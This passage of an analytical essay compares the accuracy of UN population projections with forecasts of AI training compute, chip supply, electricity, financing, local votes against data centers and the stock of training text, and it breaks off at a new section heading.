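| 20 | 12.2% | 14.5% | 30.6% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 22.6% | 41.0% |

The simple rules have an unfair advantage here because the reviewers applied them to population figures that statisticians had since corrected, while the agencies had to start from the figures of the time, which were off by 3 percent on average. After adjusting for this, the reviewers found that the agencies' errors at twenty years were about two-thirds as large as those from assuming constant growth. The agencies' detailed projections therefore beat the simple rule more clearly than the Census Bureau's did for the United States.

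Some errors were much larger than the average, and a few country forecasts were wrong by more than 50 percent. Twenty-year projections missed by 19 percent on average for countries with under 1 million people, but by only 4 percent for those with more than 100 million. Migration caused many of the worst errors, especially in the Middle East, where oil-rich countries suddenly attracted large numbers of workers. Forecasters predicted the direction of net migration correctly only 60 percent of the time.

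### Why the world totals were close

Populations change slowly because most people live for decades. In 1998 the World Bank projected that about half of the people then alive would still be alive in 2050 and would make up a third of the population. A demographer projecting fifty years ahead could therefore base a third of the total on people already born. For the same reason, projections of the number of people aged roughly 15 to 64 in large regions were usually within 2 percent of the actual number.

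Errors for different countries also partly cancel when demographers add them up. If 100 equally large countries each have an independent error of about 10 percent, the error in their total will typically be about 1 percent. Migration errors should cancel completely, because everyone who leaves one country arrives in another. But errors that countries share don't cancel. If each pair of errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the total would typically be off by about 7 percent. The UN's projections for 2000 were all too high because demographers had overestimated fertility in many countries at once.

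Making separate assumptions about births, deaths and migration lets demographers use different evidence for each and see afterwards which assumption failed. In fifteen-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN expected 12 percent too many children under five and 12 percent too few people aged 80 or over. The first error came mainly from fertility and the second from death rates, and they partly offset each other in the total population. Across countries, wrong fertility assumptions contributed three to four times as much to the errors as wrong mortality assumptions.

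Better methods seem to have improved accuracy less than one might expect. UN forecasts of growth rates improved by about a third between the late 1950s and the late 1960s, but the National Research Council found only weak signs of improvement after that. Keilman is more positive about the UN's progress and attributes part of it to better population counts. He also cites detailed studies of a few countries where more sophisticated methods added little accuracy.

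### Errors in the starting population

A projection can be wrong because its estimate of the starting population is wrong. China's 1953 census led the UN to raise its estimate of the country's population by 100 million. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, 35 million fewer than expected. Between 1951 and 1996, UN yearbooks revised their estimate of the world's 1950 population seventeen times, thirteen times upward and four downward.

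Errors in the starting population move through the age groups as people get older. In the UN's first projection for Central America, the number of people aged 35 to 39 in 1950 was 5 percent too high. The same error reappeared among people aged 40 to 44 in 1955 and 45 to 49 in 1960. Keilman followed each group this way and subtracted its starting error, which left the part caused by wrong assumptions. For Asians over 40, this more than halved the error. Starting errors matter most in short forecasts, explaining at least 60 percent of the bias after five years but only about 10 percent after thirty.

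How accurate the 1958 projection looks depends on when it is checked, because the UN revises its estimates of past populations. It now estimates that the world had 6.17 billion people in 2000, so the projection was only 1.8 percent too high. The 1996 projection, which the reviewers counted as 1 percent too high, now looks slightly too low.

Estimates of the current population are also uncertain. The UN and US Census Bureau estimates of world population for mid-2023 differed by 66 million people, or 0.8 percent. The UN reports that the latest available census data were more than fifteen years old for 23 of the 237 countries and areas in its 2024 revision.

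### Variants and past errors

For decades, the UN expressed uncertainty through high and low variants, made by raising or lowering fertility in the medium projection by half a child per woman in every country and future period. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, point out that these variants have no probability attached, so a reader cannot tell whether the population has a 60 or a 99 percent chance of ending up between them. The variants also move fertility in the same direction in all countries, so they ignore how errors in different countries partly cancel, which makes world totals more accurate than country figures.

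A forecaster can instead build an interval from past errors. Ten-year projections were within 10 percent of the later estimate for about eight countries in ten. If a country is projected to have 50 million people in ten years, the same error rates imply an 80 percent chance that it will have between 45 and 56 million. Thirty-year projections were more than 30 percent too high for one country in ten and more than 20 percent too low for another one in ten. A thirty-year projection of 50 million would therefore have an 80 percent interval of about 38 to 63 million.

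This method can be used without a theory of why the forecasts failed, but it requires future errors to resemble past ones. There are also fewer independent cases than forecasts, because one unexpected fall in births affects many successive forecasts for the same country.

### The UN's probabilistic projections

The UN released its first official probabilistic projections for all countries in July 2014, as Ševčíková, Li and colleagues (2015) report in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*, and adopted the approach for its regular projections the following year. The method uses a Bayesian hierarchical model. "Bayesian" means that the statisticians combine a prior expectation with new data, and "hierarchical" means that they estimate each country's pattern together with a worldwide one. For fertility, it works roughly as follows:

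1. The statisticians describe each country's decline with a curve. Fertility falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Five numbers set the shape of the curve.
2. Most countries have at most twelve five-year data points, too few to estimate five numbers reliably. The statisticians therefore assume that each country's numbers come from a worldwide distribution, which they estimate from all countries together.
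3. A computer draws many sets of numbers that are consistent with the data and adds random variation. This produces 2,000 possible fertility paths for each country. A similar model produces 2,000 paths for life expectancy.
4. The statisticians run each pair of paths through a cohort-component projection. The middle 95 percent of the resulting populations form the 95 percent interval.

A simplified example shows how the second step works. Suppose fertility typically falls by 0.4 children every five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between countries, and an estimate from one country's own records is a fall of 0.6. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the combined estimate is 0.42, close to the world average. If better records reduce the standard error to 0.05, the combined estimate is 0.56.

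Raftery and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to data from 1950 to 1990 and projecting the next twenty years for 159 countries. The projections were reasonably accurate, and the intervals contained about as many outcomes as they should have. This test is good evidence for the method's twenty-year forecasts but much weaker evidence for its forecasts to 2100. Their 80 percent interval for Egypt's population in 2100 runs from 96 to 184 million.

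The intervals cover only the kinds of uncertainty that statisticians put into the model. The early intervals for South Korea, for example, were based on an expected recovery in fertility that did not happen. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) adds that the UN's model treated estimates of past fertility and population as exact. The UN did not include uncertainty about future migration until 2024.

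### Current projections for the world

The UN Population Division's 2024 revision, still the latest on its website in November 2026, projects that world population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The peak is likely to come between the mid-2060s and 2100. The 2017 revision projected 11.2 billion for 2100, with a 95 percent interval of 9.5 to 13.2 billion, so the newer figure for 2100 is inside the old interval but well below the middle.

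The UN raised its estimate of the chance that world population will peak this century from 30 to 80 percent. The change mostly corrected an error the UN had made before, expecting too many births. A rise of this size does not by itself prove that the earlier probability was wrong. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, one that starts at 30 percent will later reach 80 percent in at most three cases out of eight.

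The UN now assumes a smaller recovery. In countries whose populations have already peaked, it expects average fertility to rise gradually to 1.4 children per woman by 2100, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 1.8. It gives South Korea and China at most a 0.1 percent chance of returning to 2.1 within thirty years.

The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a much earlier and lower peak, at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻. They found that fertility was still falling in 219 countries and areas, with no clear sign of lasting stabilization in any of them. The UN expects 9.8 billion people in 2054. If the economists are right, that figure is about 9 percent too high. That error would be larger than any in the UN projections for 2000 that the National Research Council reviewed, though the UN's recent projections have also been too high.

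### What AI forecasters can and cannot borrow

The United Nations describes population change as "far more predictable" than technological advance, at least in the short and medium term. But AI forecasters have some of the advantages demographers have, mostly when they forecast computing power.

A large group of teenagers makes many births likely ten years later, but AI forecasters can infer less from what already exists. Chips last for several years, and companies must order them and build data centers before using them, so forecasters know something about computing capacity in the near future. But old chips soon make up little of a fast-growing stock. If total capacity doubled every year, today's chips would provide at most an eighth of it in three years, even if none wore out. Current AI capabilities are even less useful for forecasting. Existing models usually remain usable, so the best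 score so far sets a floor, but it gives little information about how much better the next model will be.

Training compute can also be broken into parts. It equals the number of chips times the calculations each one actually performs per second times the length of the training run, whereas capability has no similar formula. A forecaster can study the parts of compute separately, as a demographer studies births and deaths, but companies often keep the figures private, so outsiders have to estimate even the present values.

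Errors are less likely to cancel in AI forecasts. Only a few companies train the largest models, and they buy similar chips, use similar methods and depend on many of the same investors. If forecasts for five equally large companies each had a typical error of 10 percent, the error in their total would be about 4.5 percent if the errors were independent and nearly 8 percent if they had a correlation of 0.5. Combining dozens of benchmarks reduces the noise from any single test, but they all measure the same few developers' models, so a general slowdown would affect most scores at once.

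Demographers can also use the history of countries where fertility fell earlier, such as Brazil, to help estimate how it might fall in Nigeria. AI forecasters have no equivalent, because nobody has been through the later stages of AI development. They could compare AI with electricity, computers or aviation, but the forecast would depend heavily on which technology they chose.

The shortage of old AI forecasts is just as serious. The UN has published 28 sets of population estimates and projections since 1951, while METR and Epoch AI introduced their main capability measures only in 2025. Researchers can extend the data series by calculating scores for older models, but they still lack a record of forecasts that people made without knowing the results.

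The record of AI forecasts should grow quickly, since a one-year forecast can fail within a year, whereas thirty-year population projections take decades to check. Accurate one-year forecasts would still be weak evidence about the next ten years, particularly if they all came from a period when the same trend continued.

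## Growth in the compute used to train AI

In November 2026, Epoch AI published these growth rates for training compute and for the spending and chips behind it:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |

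The first figure covers the period since 2020, during which training compute rose about 10,000-fold. The chip figures cover only the last two or three years. Chip sales had grown much faster in 2023, by a factor of about six, after ChatGPT set off a rush for computing power.

### Where the growth comes from

A company's compute equals its spending times the computing power it gets per dollar, so the growth factors multiply. Costs grew 3.5-fold and performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold, which gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. Measured in doublings, about three-quarters of the growth came from higher spending and a quarter from better chips.

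The close match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* used growth factors of 2.5 for costs and 1.3 for performance per dollar. Their product is about 3.3, below the report's estimate of four- to fivefold growth in training compute.

Growth in the total supply of chips can be split in the same way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70 percent a year. Multiplying 1.70 by 1.49 gives about 2.5. Their spending has not slowed in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined total of up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of this pays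 for leases and power contracts instead of chips.

The drop in chip-sales growth from sixfold to 2.5-fold could be the early part of a logistic curve or the end of a one-off surge. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the sales figures included Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin.

Recent training runs are harder to track than chip sales because companies rarely disclose them. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to show that by July 2026 the most expensive known run had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4, from early 2023. If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year, it would have cost about sixty times as much. Either companies are keeping bigger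 runs private or the trend has already slowed. We can't tell which from the published data, so the fivefold figure is much better evidence about 2020 to 2025 than about 2026.

### What five more years would cost

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. If the cost of the largest run grew 3.5-fold a year from there, it would reach this level in 2030:

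$490 million × 3.5^5 ≈ $257 billion

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that pace, one such run would cost nearly eight years of revenue. But AI companies' revenue is also growing. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion in 2030, and the run would cost a tenth of that. The projected cost is therefore affordable only if revenue grows almost as fast as cost for several more years.

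World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so $257 billion would be about a quarter of 1 percent of it. Another five years of growth at the same rate would bring the cost to $135 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. Cost growth must therefore slow by about 2035.

A lower growth rate changes the cost of a training run in 2030 far more than it changes the date when a single run would cost as much as today's world output. At 2.5-fold a year, the 2030 run would cost $48 billion instead of $257 billion, but costs would still reach today's world output by about 2039. This limit resembles the 4,000 people per square mile that Pearl considered ridiculous for the United States. Nobody doubts it, but it is too far away to show where growth will slow.

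### A rising share of the world's chips

A nearer limit comes from the supply of chips. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a leading training run occupied about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was running. Suppose the compute per run keeps growing fivefold a year, the supply grows 2.5-fold, and runs stay the same length. The share that one run needs then doubles every year:

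share after n years = 2.5% × (5/2.5)^n

| Year | Compute of the run (2025 = 1) | World capacity (2025 = 1) | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 2026 | 5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 2027 | 25 | 6.3 | 10% |
| 2028 | 125 | 16 | 20% |
| 2029 | 625 | 39 | 40% |
| 2030 | 3,125 | 98 | 80% |
| 2031 | 15,625 | 244 | 160% |

No training run can use more chips than exist. Unlike Pearl and Reed's ceiling, this one does not depend on a fitted curve, though the date when a run would reach it depends on the two growth rates. In practice the limit would come earlier, because several companies compete for chips and need many of them to serve customers. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, assumed that companies could gather only 10 to 40 percent of the available supply for one run. At the growth rates in the table, a run would reach that range between 2027 and 2029.

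Once a training run's share of the chip supply could no longer rise, its compute would grow only as fast as that supply, doubling every nine months instead of every five. Growth would still be exponential, so a forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the slowdown would wrongly predict a ceiling.

### How long a training run can last

Longer training runs can delay the chip shortage, because a company that trains for six months needs half as many chips as one that does the same work in three. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects them to stop growing at around nine months, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer run.

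A simplified calculation shows where the nine months come from. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have on a fixed date, and must use the chips and methods available when training starts. A run of L years does an amount of computing proportional to L. But it has to start L years earlier, when each chip-hour achieved less by a factor of e^(−gL), where g is the rate of progress. The company therefore wants to maximize:

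L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of chips and training methods. By Epoch's figures, chips improve 1.35-fold a year and training methods threefold, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster progress would shorten it.

If the trend since 2020 continued, training runs would reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4). Training time may already have stopped growing, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading runs had settled at around two months, far below the calculated limit.

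A two-year training run is physically possible, but companies would avoid one because they expect it to be a poor investment. They could change their minds if chips and methods improved more slowly.

### Construction times and electricity

Bigger computing projects take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the delay between deciding on a project and being able to use it:

| What a company must do | Investment | Delay |
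|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project takes. These delays slow growth because investors prefer to see what one project earns before they pay for one ten times as large. A simple extrapolation put a trillion-dollar computing cluster in about 2030, but Epoch calculated that the delays would push it back to around 2035.

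The predicted slowdown had not clearly arrived by late 2026. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that capacity sooner, the record's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to nearly eleven, a modest slowdown.

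Electricity is one reason for the delays. The power that leading training runs draw has grown 2.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI's 2030 study projects that the largest run will need about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Few power plants produce that much, and it is about a third of the 29.6 gigawatts that all AI data centers could draw, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

The world has enough electricity for this growth. Epoch's two estimates of AI's share of global electricity demand in 2030 are 1.2 and 2.4 percent. Getting enough power to one place quickly is harder, but companies can partly avoid that problem by spreading a training run over several sites, adding solar panels and batteries, or burning gas next to the data center. Construction and power can physically limit growth for a year or two at a time, but over a decade those limits depend mostly on how much companies will pay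 and what governments allow.

### Chips and memory

Limits on chip production are harder to overcome. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. AI companies could buy more of its output by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but that source of growth runs out as AI's share rises.

This is already happening with memory chips. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now tie up about half of memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by about 14 percent in 2026 as prices rise. The shortage has not stopped the AI build-out, but it makes computing power more expensive. If it slowed the yearly gain in performance per dollar from 1.49-fold to 1.3-fold while costs still grew 3.5-fold, training compute would grow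 4.6-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold.

High prices also give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, as Julian Simon argued about metals. But new factories take years to build, so memory makers have to decide now whether AI demand will last until the factories open.

### Whether investors keep paying

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. It spent $8.9 billion in the first two quarters of 2026 combined.

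Anthropic has also promised to spend far more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its funds at $131 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, writes of a "$441 billion asterisk" on the same filing, so the size of the obligation seems to depend on what is counted. On either figure, the company needs its revenue to keep growing quickly or investors to keep lending.

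Investors were lending readily until August. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to buy Google-designed chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover losses on most of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest portion with this protection and asked for 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion without it. Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

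That reading of the loans was reasonable, but the guarantees are weaker than they look because Broadcom and Google, which backs some of the data-center debt, both earn money from selling AI computing. A collapse in demand would hurt the borrower and its guarantors at the same time, much as an unexpected fall in fertility affected forecasts for many countries at once.

Shares then fell sharply in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 5.5 percent on 5 November, according to The Next Web. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. The largest technology companies also have less cash left after capital spending than before. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of them would overtake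 their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

If investors lost confidence, growth in computing capacity would take time to slow, because companies have already ordered the chips and started the buildings. This resembles population momentum. When yearly chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the latest year's chips make up about 60 percent of total capacity. If spending then stayed flat, the next year's purchases would still add about 90 percent to that total, because the chips would be better. Training compute could keep growing rapidly for a year or more after investors lost confidence, so new orders and borrowing are better early indicators of a slowdown.

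Of the possible limits on compute growth, funding is the most like fertility, because it depends on people's choices. Investors could stop paying for larger training runs while electricity and chips were still plentiful. An engineer's estimate of the maximum possible compute would not predict that decision.

### Votes against data centers

Residents can also refuse data centers. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on them, and nearly all went against the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents were concerned about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

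*Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) lists organized resistance among six barriers to AI's expansion, along with energy shortages and poor returns on investment. It uses the kind of feedback diagram that underlies *The Limits to Growth*. According to the paper, each fix for a shortage lets companies expand a little longer but shifts more of the burden onto local communities, which strengthens the opposition. The diagram gives a plausible cause for a slowdown, but it has no growth rates, so it can't be used to predict when one would come.

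Forty-one local votes probably won't reduce the world's computing capacity much, because a company that loses in one town can apply to another. The votes may delay projects by months, which is costly because chips become outdated so quickly. The larger risk to the trend is that states or national governments adopt the same restrictions, since companies would have fewer places to build. Those restrictions would also be a choice that voters could later reverse.

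### The case that growth continues to 2030

Epoch AI argued in *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, that companies can overcome all these obstacles for the rest of the decade. Training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch found nothing that was clearly about to stop that growth. Developers had already planned clusters that would keep the trend going until about 2028, and AI revenue was growing about threefold a year. Synthetic and non-text data could make up for a shortage of human writing. On this view, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion.

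The study lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons growth could be slower than it forecasts. The forecast has done well so far, with chip supply growing slightly faster than the 2.3-fold a year it assumed.

Its case also depends on companies having room to take a larger share of the world's chips, and there is good evidence that they do. Epoch's median estimates give OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) the equivalent of a combined 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, the equivalent of around 16 million H100s were operating worldwide, and the five labs used about 38 percent of them. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were operating, and the labs used 51 percent. The five labs therefore probably used less than half of the world's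 operating chips, but this is not certain.

The labs could also move computing power from research to their largest training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that these runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments and on producing training data. A company could double the size of its final run by cutting back on these, but it would then have fewer experiments to learn from when training the next model.

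A single training run has a lot of room to take a larger share of chip capacity, but that room is temporary. By the study's figures, if chip capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, fourfold annual growth in training compute would raise a single run's share from 2.5 percent in 2025 to 40 percent in 2030. Fivefold growth would raise it to 121 percent, which is impossible unless runs also get longer. So the forecast of 1,000 times more compute is feasible, but only with growth near the bottom of the historical range, and it would use up most of this room.

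Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion for whole companies in May 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could keep quadrupling only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

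## The supply of training data

A larger training run usually needs more text as well as more chips, but the supply of human writing grows far more slowly than companies' computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year. The compute that developers spend on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was growing fourfold a year. Several researchers have therefore forecast when human writing will run out. Like Pearl's population forecasts, these depend on an estimated ceiling, and that estimate has already changed a great deal.

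### Estimating the stock of text

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. Common words become one token and rare words several. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens that splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. A token averages about 0.8 English words, so a book of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens.

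Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, separately estimated the supply of ordinary and high-quality text. For ordinary text, one of their methods multiplied the number of internet users by a constant amount of writing per person, using the UN's projections for future population. They concluded that this text would last until at least 2030. For high-quality text, they added up digitized books, scientific papers and public code, assumed that these would make up 30 to 50 percent of a good training set, and scaled up the total to 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, with an upper estimate of 21 trillion tokens. They expected developers to use all the high-quality text between 2023 and 2027.

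Developers soon passed that limit. According to Epoch AI's list of training sets, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion a year later. The 2022 forecast was roughly right about how fast training sets would grow but wrong about the limit.

A revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) raised its estimate of the usable stock to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. It started from the roughly 510 trillion tokens of text on web pages that search engines index, kept only the share good enough for training, and then increased the total because developers can use the same text more than once. If a quarter of the text is good enough and reuse is equivalent to having 2.5 times as much of it, the result is about 320 trillion.

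The estimate of the stock of training text rose nearly thirtyfold in under two years, although the amount of text in the world had barely changed. Two findings explain most of the increase. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than curated collections, which made the estimated stock five times as large. Training on the same text more than once added another factor of 2 to 5. Known copper reserves have grown for a similar reason.

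### When demand reaches the stock

The 2024 revision gave an 80 percent chance that models would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. A simple calculation gives a date close to that median. If a training set of D tokens grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a fixed stock S after ln(S/D)/ln(g) years. The table starts from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and uses two growth factors, the paper's 2.4 and the higher 3.7 from Epoch AI's website.

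| Usable stock (trillion tokens) | Used up at 2.4× a year | Used up at 3.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | mid-2026 | late 2025 |
| 300 | late 2027 | mid-2026 |
| 600 | mid-2028 | early 2027 |
| 1,000 | early 2029 | mid-2027 |
| 3,000 | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |

Doubling the stock from 300 to 600 trillion tokens delays the date by nine or ten months at the slower growth rate and by about six at the faster one. Letting the stock grow by 3 percent a year adds about six weeks. By contrast, the US population passed Pearl and Reed's limit in the late 1960s and still has not reached twice that number. An error in the ceiling changes the date much less if demand more than doubles every year.

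The date also depends on how companies choose to train. Companies often use more text than would give the best results for their training compute, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. If they train on five times as many tokens per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), they need √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. That brings the date forward by about a year.

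Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens were exactly on the 2.4-fold trend, which would have reached 86 trillion by April 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether training sets grew that large, because most leading developers no longer publish their size. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, but this looks like a rough estimate from the model's compute. Trinity Large used 17 trillion in early 2026, but it came from a small company, so it is weak evidence about the largest models.

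Running out of new text would not stop progress at once. A common scaling law separates the effects of model size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L and E are again the prediction error and its floor. The other letters are fitted constants. If D stops growing, the last term stays fixed, but a larger model can still reduce the middle one. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that larger models could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute, or nearly three years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. After that, the gains would level off.

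### Using the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure what repeated text is worth. One model went through 44 billion tokens four times, and its error was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They fitted this formula:

D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

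U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful.

| Passes through the text | Value compared with one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Four passes are almost as good as four times the text, but the next 36 together add only about as much as 11 times the text. Even this is too favourable, because the formula leaves out the harm that repetition can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that each extra pass does more damage than the last, especially to large models with little text. The model starts to memorize its training text, and its predictions on new text eventually get worse. Given 500 million unique tokens and the same compute, a model trained for three passes did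 clearly better than one a third of its size trained for ten.

Developers can reduce the damage with stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes memorizing harder. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. They also averaged the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, which is called ensembling. Combined with larger models, these changes needed about one-fifth of the text to match the best result of ordinary repeated training. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with rules for adjusting the training settings as models grow. With these rules, results kept improving beyond the modest amount of compute at which an earlier recipe began to get worse.

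A fivefold saving in data would delay the date by just under two years at 2.4-fold annual growth. But Kim and colleagues measured that saving on 200 million tokens, and Qwen3 used 180,000 times as many. They expect the saving to persist with more text, though that is another extrapolation. The method also takes far more computing power, so it would help most if companies had plenty of chips but little text.

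### Text written by models

AI models can easily produce enough text for training. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, about as much as all the high-quality text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. But a model trained on another model's output can inherit that model's mistakes and omissions.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Gal and colleagues, 2024) found that indiscriminate training on model output makes rare material disappear. Suppose one text in every 1,000 mentions an unusual fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a second model trained only on those texts cannot learn it. After five such rounds, the chance that the fact has disappeared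 is about 73 percent. Family names die out in much the same way, when no one who carries a name happens to have children who pass it on.

The example assumes that developers throw away all the human text each time, which they have no reason to do. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a critique that many of the catastrophic results depend on unrealistic training setups. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reports research suggesting that even a tiny amount of human data may prevent collapse. Filtering also helps, although *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that cleaning and watermarking can fail.

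Developers will find it harder to separate new human text from AI text. The research organization Pew found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch, according to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026). Total web text may therefore keep growing while new human writing grows much more slowly.

Mixing synthetic text with web text has made training much faster. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). When a third of the text was web pages rewritten by another model, models reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on web text, and training only on machine-written textbooks was clearly worse. The comparison used unfiltered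 web pages, so some of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad writing. The benefit also seemed smaller for larger models.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a model trained on 23 billion tokens of its partly synthetic dataset matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text. The reduction in tokens was 7.7-fold against web text but only 2.7-fold against an earlier synthetic dataset. The 2.7-fold figure is a better guide to future gains, since leading developers already filter and rewrite their text. The method is now used at large scale: Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large. But rewriting starts from human text, so it can make existing information easier to learn but adds little new information.

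### Private and purchased text

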